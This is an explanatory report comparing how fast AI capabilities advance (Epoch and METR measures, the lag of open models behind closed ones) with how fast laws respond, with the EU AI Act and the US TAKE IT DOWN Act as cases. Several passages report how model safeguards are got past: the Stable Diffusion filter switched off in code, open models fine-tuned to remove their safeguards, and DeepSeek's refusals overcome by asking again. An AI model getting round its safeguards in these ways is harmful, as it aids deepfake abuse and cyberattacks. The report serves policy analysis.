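# Institutional Response Times and the Speed of AI Capability Growth

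## What is the pace mismatch, and what has it to do with releasing AI models?

The pace mismatch is the gap between how fast AI models gain new abilities and how fast laws, technical standards, detection tools and professional rules respond to the resulting harms. For example, the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act on 21 April 2021, and the European Parliament approved it almost three years later, in March 2024. In between, OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable model GPT-4 less than four months later, in March 2023. The Commission's draft dealt with AI systems built for specific purposes and, as Tekla Emborg pointed out in Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023), did not define general-purpose AI, which OpenAI was selling by the time the negotiations ended.

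Negotiators added rules for general-purpose models to the EU AI Act while it was being drafted. Reuel and Undheim (2024) note in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* that this was possible only because the text was still open, and that the Act might have been largely ineffective for such models if they had taken off after it was enacted. The slow process therefore also helped, because a faster legislature would have finished the law without rules for these models.

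The general claim is that by the time an institution has dealt with the harm from one set of models, developers have released others that cause a new harm or defeat the institution's new safeguard. If that is right, the way developers release models matters because it determines how much warning everyone else gets, and it matters most for models that nobody can withdraw after release.

### Older versions of the idea

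The American sociologist William Ogburn described something similar, which he called cultural lag, in *Social Change* (1922). He claimed that material culture (tools, machines, buildings) usually changes before the laws, customs and institutions that people adapt to it, and that a period of maladjustment follows. In one of his examples, machinery injured American workers for decades before the states passed workmen's compensation laws. His claim is about order and delay, so it would hold even if technology advanced at a constant speed.

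David Collingridge's dilemma, from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), is that people can change a technology cheaply early in its life, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. A parliament able to legislate in a week would still face this dilemma, since its members would not know what to put in the law. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can correct later.

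The idea of the pacing problem comes from a 2011 book by the legal scholar Gary Marchant and his co-authors on the growing gap between emerging technologies and legal and ethical oversight. Marchant argued that the gap grows because technology accelerates while legislatures, agencies and courts keep their old speed or slow down. Reuel and Undheim quote a later version by Wallach and Marchant (2019), in which regulators fail to have tailored measures ready by the time new applications start to affect society. Few laws on any subject would meet that standard. Some of the slowness is deliberate. Reuel and Undheim acknowledge that political thinkers treat stable legislation as a precondition of due process and legal certainty.

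Ogburn's claim would be weakened if institutions regularly changed before the technology did, Collingridge's if early forecasts of harm were accurate, and Marchant's if the gap between institutions and technology stayed the same size.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. The report reviews the science with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. Its example of the mismatch is rules that use training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model, to decide which developers have extra duties. The AI Act sets one such threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Developers have since made large gains by letting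 a finished model do more computing while it works on an answer, and a training-compute threshold does not count that extra computing.

The passage gives no figures for either speed, so it is better evidence of what a large group of experts believes than of how big the gap is. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data. This is very close to Collingridge's dilemma, except that the technology keeps changing while the evidence comes in.

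### Open weights

A model's weights are the numerical parameters it uses to turn an input into an output. A developer can keep them private and let customers use the model through an app or an API, an interface through which other software sends requests. Or the developer can publish them as open weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. People often call such models open source, but they usually use the term loosely. Meta's Llama models, for instance, come with restrictive licences and without the training code.

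Releasing an open model is irreversible, because anyone who kept a copy can keep using it or post it elsewhere. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take the model down, which according to Bengio and colleagues is a real barrier for many casual users. The company that hosts a closed model can fix a fault for all users at once, but when the developer of an open model publishes a fix, users have to install it themselves. Users can also remove an open model's safeguards, for example by fine-tuning the model (training it further) on harmful material.

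Model weights shared with a limited group may still spread further. In 2023 Meta offered Llama to researchers on request, and the model leaked online a week later (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, 2024).

Supporters of open weights acknowledge the risks. Microsoft, Meta, NVIDIA and others signed the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* in July 2026, which concedes "real and distinct risks" in the text reprinted by IT-Online's *Tech leaders clash over open source AI* (2026). The signatories weigh these risks against more competition, lower costs and customers' control over their own data and models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports another common defence, that broad access lets more researchers audit models and find their weaknesses. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also calls open models a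 powerful driver of innovation, but concludes that developers should not release a model at all if they cannot release it safely.

The difference is large for a slow institution. Suppose a regulator needs two years to act on some harm. If the model is closed, the regulator can still order its developer to change or withdraw it then. If the weights are public, the regulator lost that option the day they were released. It can still act against people who misuse the model or sites that host it, or strengthen the defences of likely victims, but nobody can apply Collingridge's advice to the model itself.

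### The argument for gradual exposure

One answer to the mismatch is to introduce AI to the public in small steps. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues for this. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is its term for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans.) It argues that most expert predictions about AI have been wrong so far, so planning without real-world experience does not work well. It concludes that developers should release successively more powerful systems and learn from how they are used. In its view, a gradual transition, unlike a sudden one, gives people time to find out what they want, adapt the economy and put regulation in place while the systems are weak and the stakes are low, before much stronger ones arrive.

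In Collingridge's terms, this is an attempt to get the knowledge early, while change is still easy. It works only if somebody notices the harm, draws the lesson and acts on it before the next large step. OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans if the balance between the benefits and dangers of deployment shifted, and allowed that developers might have to slow down to give society time to adapt. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI leaders Altman and Pachocki (2026) call for an international organisation that could, among other things, slow frontier development (work on the most capable models) when necessary so that "societal resilience, safety, and alignment can keep pace". That reads as an admission that small steps may not be enough if they come too quickly.

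*Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, applies this reasoning to open models. According to the essay, voters and governments hate to prepare for disasters but react strongly, perhaps too strongly, after a first small one. Criminals will use open models for hacking, the damage may run to billions of dollars, and governments will step in long before the internet collapses. The essay predicts a similar course for biological weapons. AI will make an attacker twice as effective before it makes one a thousand times as effective, and the first deaths from an AI-assisted attack will lead to a ban. On this view, campaigners who press for restrictions now would use up their political capital on a fight they would lose anyway.

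The essay also gives what it considers the strongest counterargument. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack in the short interval between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that attacks happen at random, once every two years on average, and that models go from slightly useful to extremely useful for an attacker within one year. The chance of no attack in that year, and therefore no warning, is e<sup>−0.5</sup>, or about 61%. The essay replies that better tools would probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly. For hacking, by contrast, where attempts happen every day, the chance of no warning is practically zero. The argument from gradual exposure is therefore much stronger for common harms, such as fraud or deepfakes (realistic synthetic or altered images and recordings of people), than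 for rare and catastrophic ones.

### Three things called gradual

People use "gradual" to mean at least three things, and can easily support one with an argument that only works for another.

Gradual release here means that developers release a series of models, each only somewhat stronger than the last. Each release tests how society responds, and gives legislators, teachers and police forces a chance to adjust to a weaker model before a stronger one arrives.

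In a staged release, the developer gives a model to selected testers first and to the public later. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes two forms. The developer can gradually widen access to a hosted model, and update it or shut it down if testers find a problem. Or the developer can offer the model through an API for a while, then publish the weights if confident that the systemic risk is minimal. Both forms give the developer time to find faults, but a few months with selected testers will not give a legislature time to pass a law. If the developer does publish the weights, nobody can reverse that step, however careful the earlier stages were.

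The delay between closed models and open ones of similar ability also makes release gradual. It lets people study a capability in a controlled setting before it becomes openly available, which gives them some of what the policy researcher Helen Toner calls an adaptation buffer. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, an undated post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a lag of a year or two as both the ideal and the status quo. Bengio and colleagues put the lag at less than one year in February 2026, and *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts it at about six months. These estimates use different methods, or state none, so they do not prove that the lag is shrinking, though Bengio and colleagues report a narrower gap than a year before.

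This delay is less dependable than the other two arrangements because no one is in charge of it. It is a by-product of competition, and the next strong open model could end it. To address that case, the forum post proposes a mandatory disclosure period of fixed length, in which defenders could use the model before its developer publishes the weights.

The meanings are easy to confuse in the case of the language model GPT-2. In 2019 OpenAI first published only a smaller version, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. It released the full model later that year. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, OpenAI now regards holding back the full model as "outsized caution" from a time when it expected AGI to arrive in one leap. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, objects that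 the GPT-2 release was already an example of the step-by-step approach. The confusion arises partly because OpenAI was both releasing one system in stages and making a series of increasingly capable models public.

### When a response starts and ends

An institution's response time is the interval between a starting event and an end event, and both must be stated before anyone can judge whether the institution responded in time. The AI Act shows how much the result can depend on which events are chosen. The table uses the dates that Reuel and Undheim give, the date of ChatGPT's release, and the Act's timetable as it stood in 2024, under which its provisions were due to take effect between six and 36 months after publication.

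| Start | End | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal, April 2021 | Parliament's approval, March 2024 | about 35 months |
| ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | Parliament's approval, March 2024 | about 15 months |
| ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | First provisions take effect | at least 21 months |
| ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | Last provisions take effect | at least 51 months |

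All four figures describe the same law, so a defender of the EU's speed could cite 15 months and a critic could cite 51.

Bernardi and colleagues offer a useful way to sort the possible starting events by dividing the path to damage from AI into development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. In their example, a criminal uses a model to write phishing emails aimed at particular people (use), gets into an arms manufacturer's computers (initial harm) and sells its secrets to a foreign state, which leads to further loss of life (impact). A first demonstration belongs to development, mass availability to diffusion, and the first documented harm comes later still. These events can happen years apart or at nearly the same time. Emborg notes that Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users and ChatGPT took two months.

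Each starting event biases the measured response time. Institutions look slow if we count from the first demonstration, since hardly anyone would legislate on the strength of a laboratory result, and quick if we count from a bill's proposal, which leaves out the time before anyone began to draft. The first documented harm is probably the fairest starting point for judging whether people were protected, but its date depends on who was looking. It also excludes action taken before any harm occurred, which Bernardi and colleagues call proactive adaptation, and so makes institutions look slower than they are.

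The end of a response needs the same care, and it differs between the four kinds of institution that have had to deal with generative AI. For legislatures it may be a bill's adoption, its entry into force or its first enforcement, and a statute such as the American TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, on non-consensual intimate images, has a separate date for each. Standards bodies write technical specifications, such as those for provenance, the information attached to a file that records how someone made and edited it. A specification has little effect until companies build it into cameras, software and websites. The makers of detection tools can respond within weeks, but a detector may stop working when the next model appears, so its useful life matters as much as its release date. Professional bodies and the organisations around them, such as courts, universities and newsrooms, can often change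 a rule without legislation. It can be hard to tell whether they are giving advice or imposing an obligation, and guidance that members may ignore is a much earlier and weaker end point than a rule with a penalty.

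## How long is a generation of AI capability?

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, 29 months later. In the following eleven months it released GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.3 Codex, 5.4, 5.5 and 5.6, an average of one every eight weeks. A generation of OpenAI's models therefore lasts about two and a half years if only whole-number versions count as new generations, or about two months if decimal versions count too.

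Version numbers are a poor guide to the length of a generation. GPT-5.1 scored slightly lower than GPT-5 on the index described below (149.6 against 150), so its release gave institutions little new to respond to. The useful unit is a capability generation, a step large enough to create a new harm or defeat an existing safeguard. Nobody publishes a regular measure of such steps, but researchers do publish measures of general capability, and estimates of a generation's length based on these range from weeks to well over a year.

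### Records and points on Epoch AI's index

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch chose an arbitrary scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

GPT-4 led the index for about a year. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead has changed hands 17 times and the median stay at the top has been about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

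Many of the record changes behind the seven-week figure were tiny. In Epoch AI's table of record-setting models, GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points in June 2026, when the 90% confidence interval around each score was about six points wide. The frequent record changes are better evidence of how closely the companies compete than of how often AI models become able to do something new.

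The yearly rise is more informative. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models. These models work through intermediate steps before they answer. Models that don't do this improved by 6 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that the pace increased in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to 15. At 14 points a year, a gain the size of that from GPT-4 to GPT-5 (about 24 points) would take about 20 months.

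### METR's task lengths

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs models on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which the model succeeds half the time.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, one of 320 minutes. That is log<sub>2</sub>(320/60), or about 2.4 doublings, which makes one doubling every 113 days or so. METR fits a trend to many models rather than two, and its result depends on the first year it includes:

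| Models included | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Since 2019 | about 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 89 days |

A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It used METR's stricter horizon, the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time. AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* had estimated roughly eight months for cyber tasks. Recent estimates for METR's tasks are around three to four months, though it would be a mistake to treat the doubling time as a constant.

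METR warns against relying on its longest measurements. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" and said that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. Other tests have similar limits. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report largely drafted by language models under human direction, notes that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that the best models score too high for the test to separate them. Faster progress makes benchmarks saturate sooner, which makes the pace of that progress harder to measure.

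The pace could also change. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model how AI's help with AI research could make progress accelerate without additional people or computing power. In their model, progress accelerates if each extra point on Epoch's index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the figure has been 9% since coding agents appeared, and that it is rising. They caution that METR's measure and Epoch's index both have flaws, and that models may improve at AI research without improving as much at other valuable work.

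None of these measures has a threshold at which a harm begins. A model whose horizon grows from four hours to eight may be much more useful to a programmer but no more useful to someone who wants to fake a photograph of a classmate.

### Steps that changed what an abuser could do

Counting the steps directly works better for deepfakes and cloned voices. The table lists five between 2022 and 2025. It dates each from when the public could use the tool, because abusers cannot use a tool that is only demonstrated in a laboratory.

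| Date | What an abuser could newly do | Model or tool | Open weights? | Months since previous step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Make realistic images on a home computer, with no working filter | Stable Diffusion | Yes | – |
| January 2023 | Clone a voice from about a minute of speech through a cheap website | ElevenLabs | No; the open model XTTS followed in September 2023 | 5 |
| May 2023 | Put a face from a single photograph into an existing video | roop | Yes | 4 |
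| June 2024 | Make a realistic short video from a sentence or a photograph | Kling, Dream Machine | No; the open model HunyuanVideo followed in December 2024 | 13 |
| May 2025 | Make video in which people speak, with matching sound | Veo 3 | No; the open model Ovi followed in October 2025 | 11 |

OpenAI showed a good image generator, DALL-E 2, in April 2022, but ran it on its own computers and blocked many requests. Four months later, Stability AI published the weights of another generator, Stable Diffusion, and users could switch off its safety filter by changing a line or so of code. Within weeks, programmers combined it with DreamBooth, a technique from Google researchers that teaches an image model a particular person's face from a few photographs. Someone with a decent graphics card and some patience could then make sexual images of a person they knew.

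Voice cloning was also possible earlier. In 2022 an open program called Tortoise could imitate voices, but slowly. ElevenLabs made it quick and easy, and within days of the launch, users of the forum 4chan were posting fake recordings of celebrities. In the same month, Microsoft researchers described VALL-E, which needed only three seconds of speech, but did not release it.

Face-swapping in video dates from 2017, but the older programs needed hundreds of pictures of the target and many hours of training. Roop needed one picture and no training. This made far more people possible victims, since almost everybody has one photograph online. Two years after Roop, Veo 3 users no longer had to make a voice separately and fit it to the lips.

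The gaps between the five steps are 5, 4, 13 and 11 months, an average of a little over eight. With so few steps, the average is not very meaningful, and the choice of steps is debatable. One could add March 2025, when OpenAI let ChatGPT users edit a photograph by typing an instruction, although Stable Diffusion already allowed this for people with more skill. Adding it would split the last gap into nine months and two. One could also date realistic video to 2023, when the company Runway was already selling cruder clips. OpenAI's Sora 2, released in September 2025, is not counted as a new step because it did much the same as Veo 3.

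The number of steps also depends on the institution. A legislature writing a law on deepfakes in general faces all five. A telephone regulator concerned with cloned voices faced one large step, in January 2023, and later improvements in voice quality mostly made the same fraud cheaper and more convincing. A court judging whether a video is genuine faced three, about a year apart. The pooled list therefore overstates the difficulty for institutions with narrow jobs. It understates the difficulty for makers of detection tools, because a new generator can make a detector less accurate even if it gives abusers no new ability.

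In three of the five cases, the first widely available tool was closed, and an open model of the same kind followed eight, six and five months later. These intervals show when an open model could do the same kind of task, even if it did it less well. Ovi, for example, made five-second clips and was clearly not as good as Veo 3. The gap in quality may matter less for abuse than it seems, since a fake only has to convince the people who see it.

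### How far open models are behind

In May 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate of the lag for language models, based on test scores and covering 1 January to 28 May. For each day in that period, it took the open model with the highest index score so far and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The time since that date is the day's lag, which averaged four months over the period.

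The estimated lag depends a lot on how Epoch defines "significantly better". Epoch resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. It counted the open model as caught up if it beat the older record-holder in as few as 5% of these recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months.

The gap in points also suggests a longer lag. The best open models were on average 8 points behind the frontier, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. At 14 points a year, the frontier takes about seven months to gain 8 points. Four months is therefore the most favourable estimate of how far behind open models are.

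Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be even larger. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. The index also leaves out models with too few public results, which can include closed developers' strongest unreleased models.

The lag also varies around its average. It tends to grow as closed developers release stronger models, then drop when a strong open model arrives. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, scored 152.0 in Epoch AI's later table. The first closed model to exceed that score was Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, so the lag was seven months on a plain comparison of scores. A month after GLM-5.2, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 157.3, which a closed model had first exceeded in March 2026. Its lag was about five months, counted to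 the end of July, when Moonshot had promised to publish the weights.

The lag between closed and open models varies more over a longer period. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* uses a separate test, WeirdML, and finds that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, came four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, though it did not fully catch up.

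It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. Epoch earlier estimated a lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so on its measure the lag grew slightly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, drawing on external data, describes a lag that shrank over two years to between four and eight months.

The lag matters most directly for cyberattacks, and AISI has measured it on its own tests. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with older closed models on two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking an encryption scheme, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

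The second kind is a simulated company network that the model must attack on its own from start to finish. One of these has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Combined with the earlier results, this gives an overall estimated lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten in AISI's internal tests through most of 2025.

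AISI states several limits. It did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimates them slightly. The comparison on simulated networks is the weaker of the two because there are only a few networks, and they have no active defenders. The results cover only cyber abilities, and they do not predict whether open models will soon match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models of April 2026 that showed some of the largest jumps AISI had seen.

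Later evidence partly supports that last limit. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 on writing attacks for 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. The methods differ, so this does not show that the lag has grown since July, but it is a reason not to extrapolate from ten months to seven to four and expect parity next year.

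The lag in ability also leaves out differences in safeguards and price. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but that asking a few more times overcame the refusal. A full run on a simulated network cost roughly $85 with either of the closed Claude models and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one run with a Claude model.

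### Should institutions be measured against diffusion instead?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would object to most of the above. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) separates three stages: inventing AI methods, building products with them, and the spread of those products through the economy. Benchmarks track the early stages, but people feel the effects in the last one, which is slow because companies have to reorganise, workers have to learn, and dangerous uses face regulation and liability. The paper's main precedent is electricity. Factories took decades to use it well because they had to change their whole layout. If AI follows the same course, a law that takes three years may still arrive in time.

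There is a lot of evidence for this in professional work. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won’t Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, point out that better models have not yet led to more reliable legal products, since lawyers need time to adapt their working methods. American rules against practising law without a licence hold back services that would advise the public directly. Judges and clients can read only so fast, whatever the software can write. Researchers in the field also seem to expect a long delay. In a survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date at which AI researchers expected machines to outperform humans at every task was 2047, and the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. (The wording of the question alone can shift such answers by ten to 15 years.)

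Consumers, however, have taken up AI quickly. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use the leading systems every week and that AI spread faster than the personal computer. In some countries more than half the population uses it, although the rate is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. New features can spread even faster than the first chatbots. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said that more than 130 million people made over 700 million pictures with ChatGPT's new image generator in the week or so after its release in March 2025.

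Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such figures overstate how much people use generative AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used it, but most did so rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They also argue that the comparison with the personal computer is unfair, because computers were expensive and a chatbot is free to try.

This is a good reply to the question of when AI will transform the economy, but it does not work for deepfakes. Someone who uses an image generator for ten minutes a year, to make one sexual picture of a colleague, barely registers in statistics on working hours but has still done all the damage. The low cost that makes the comparison with the computer unfair also helps the damage spread.

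Misuse also needs very few people. If one in 100,000 of those 700 million weekly users wanted to defraud or humiliate somebody, that would be 7,000 people. The fraction is illustrative, since Bengio and colleagues say that such harms are well documented but that systematic data on how common they are is limited. The obstacles that Curl and colleagues describe, such as licensing boards and clients who insist on understanding their contracts, do not apply to these users.

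The slow diffusion of AI among everyone else may make things worse. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, a critic of open release, observes that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, takes the opposing view in the same article. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against a breach, and he argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. That is plausible for a technology company with its own security engineers. But a hospital has to buy the defence, test it and train its staff, so it is subject to the slow diffusion that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, while its attackers are not.

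Narayanan and Kapoor think the main defences against misuse should be placed with the likely targets and the services an attacker has to pass through, for example in email filters, rather than in the model. But those defences have to be ready when attackers start using AI, long before the average firm has adopted it.

So the right measure depends on the harm. For job losses, or for the reliability of AI advice in medicine and law, diffusion is the better measure, and institutions have years to respond. For fraud, sexual deepfakes and cyberattacks, the time to respond starts when a motivated person can get a usable tool.

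### The intervals to compare with institutions

For laws, standards and professional rules on synthetic media, the most relevant interval is the time between steps in abuse, which was four to 13 months between 2022 and 2025. Where the first tool was closed, institutions had another five to eight months before an open model of the same kind appeared. For cyberattacks, open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, and the latest estimate is closer to six or seven.

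A generation of general AI capability lasts between three or four months, the recent doubling time on METR's tasks, and about 20 months, the time for another gain the size of GPT-4 to GPT-5. The top model on Epoch's index has changed every seven weeks, but that interval is too short to use because many of the changes were too small for anyone outside the industry to notice.

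## How long has legislation taken?

In the United States, seven years and five months passed between the first press report about sexual deepfakes and a federal law against publishing them. In December 2017, the journalist Samantha Cole described in Motherboard, an online magazine, how a Reddit user called "deepfakes" had put the faces of famous actresses into pornographic videos. President Trump signed the law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, on 19 May 2025. Counted from the bill's introduction, the process took eleven months.

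Sexual deepfakes are a favourable case for fast legislation. Hardly anyone defended them, the victims were easy to identify, and politicians of both parties wanted to act. CAID, which tracks state bills on AI, suggests that states may have responded faster to deepfakes than to any other AI issue. New statutes on more contested subjects will probably take longer.

### From the first deepfakes to a federal crime

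In 2018 US senators considered three bills that mentioned deepfakes, according to Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025), but none became law. *The Current Landscape of Deepfake Legislation in the United States* (Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo, 2025), an analysis of 319 state bills, found that California, Texas and Virginia passed the first deepfake laws in 2019. Virginia extended its offence of sharing intimate images to cover fake ones, California gave victims a right to sue, and Texas dealt only with elections.

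Congress then missed a good opportunity to address deepfakes in 2022, when it gave people a federal right to sue over intimate images published without their consent. Deepfakes were more than four years old by then, but the law does not explicitly mention altered images. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) describes it as unsettled whether the right to sue covers them. Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion later in 2022.

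Cases in schools seem to have moved Congress more than earlier cases involving celebrities. In October 2023, girls at schools in Texas and New Jersey learned that boys had used AI apps to make naked pictures of them. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in June 2024. The Senate passed it that December, but the House did not vote on it before the session ended, so Cruz reintroduced it in January 2025.

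The Act has two parts. The criminal part, which took effect immediately, makes it an offence to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is real or a "digital forgery". If the person is an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publication caused harm or was intended to, and that the image is not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for images of adults and three for images of minors.

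Under the other part, websites and apps that host users' content had until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process. They must now take down an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, enforces this part.

Response times for the Act range from 11 months to almost nine years, depending on the events chosen. The table counts in months.

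| Start | Signature, May 2025 | First conviction, April 2026 | Platform duties, May 2026 | First sentence, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First press report, December 2017 | 89 | 100 | 101 | 105 |
| Stable Diffusion's release, August 2022 | 33 | 44 | 45 | 49 |
| Introduction of the bill, June 2024 | 11 | 22 | 23 | 27 |

The bill's introduction is the least informative starting point, because it leaves out every earlier bill that failed. Congress took about 77 months from the end of 2018, when a senator introduced the Malicious Deep Fake Prohibition Act. The 2017 date is right for the first victims, but deepfakes were still laborious to make then, so few people were at risk and a legislator could reasonably have treated them as a minor problem. August 2022 is probably the fairest start for the harm in its present form, in which a schoolboy can victimise a classmate. Congress took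 33 months from then to create the offence and 45 to make platforms remove the images.

Cloned voices, one-photo face swaps and realistic short videos all became widely available during those 33 months, and Google released Veo 3 the day after Trump signed the Act. The law still covers forgeries made with these tools, because it applies to AI and any other technology. An image counts as a digital forgery only if a reasonable viewer could not tell it from a real one, according to the National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026), so better models may bring more images under the law. Congress was slow to pass the Act, but it did not fall further behind with each new model.

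### The first prosecution

The first person convicted under the Act was James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio. He harassed at least six women with real and AI-generated nude images between December 2024 and June 2025, according to *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio). He sent a fake pornographic video of one woman to her colleagues. He also used the faces of local boys to make sexual images and posted more than 700 images to a website devoted to child sexual abuse.

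Local police charged him with misdemeanours in January 2025, and after his release he kept harassing the women. More misdemeanour charges followed in April. In June, after other women had come forward, the police passed the case to the FBI. He pleaded guilty in April 2026. *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reported in September that a federal court had sentenced him to 15 years.

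The TAKE IT DOWN Act can account for only a small part of Strahler's sentence. Its maximum prison term for publishing a forgery is two years, or three if the victim is a minor, and it could apply only to what he published after 19 May 2025, roughly the last month of his campaign. He also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, both federal crimes long before Stable Diffusion was released.

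The FTC had only just begun enforcing the TAKE IT DOWN Act by the autumn of 2026. In the week before the May deadline, its chairman wrote to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of their duties (FTC, 2026). The FTC then sent warning letters to several platforms it did not name. A platform risks a fine of up to $53,088 per violation, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026). In late September, the FTC was still asking victims to come forward in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), and it does not appear to have sued anyone under the Act by then.

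### When the states acted

Most states acted on deepfakes long before Congress did, though most did not act as early as 2019. Ballotpedia, a non-profit that tracks American politics, counted 174 state laws on deepfakes from 2019 to 10 July 2025, 82% of them from 2024 and 2025. In *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019*, Ryan (2026) added 58 laws for the first seven months of 2026.

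| Period | State deepfake laws |
|---|---|
| 2019 to 2023 | about 31 |
| 2024 | about 79, including 52 by 10 July |
| 2025, to 10 July | 64 |
| 2026, to late July | 58 |

The totals for 2019 to 2023 and for the whole of 2024 are calculated from Ballotpedia's percentage, so they may be off by one or two. That error is small compared with the increase, from about six state laws a year to almost 80.

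The number of states with a law shows when the typical state responded. Ballotpedia's reports give these totals for sexual and political deepfakes:

| Date | States with a law on sexual deepfakes | States with a law on political deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 32 | 21 |
| July 2025 | 45 | 28 |
| January 2026 | 46 | 28 |
| July 2026 | 48 | 33 |

Because there were so few deepfake laws of any kind before 2024, the median state probably passed its first law on sexual deepfakes during that year. That is more than six years after Cole's first article, but only about two years after the release of Stable Diffusion. Only five states were left without such a law by July 2025, so the slower growth since then does not mean that legislators lost interest.

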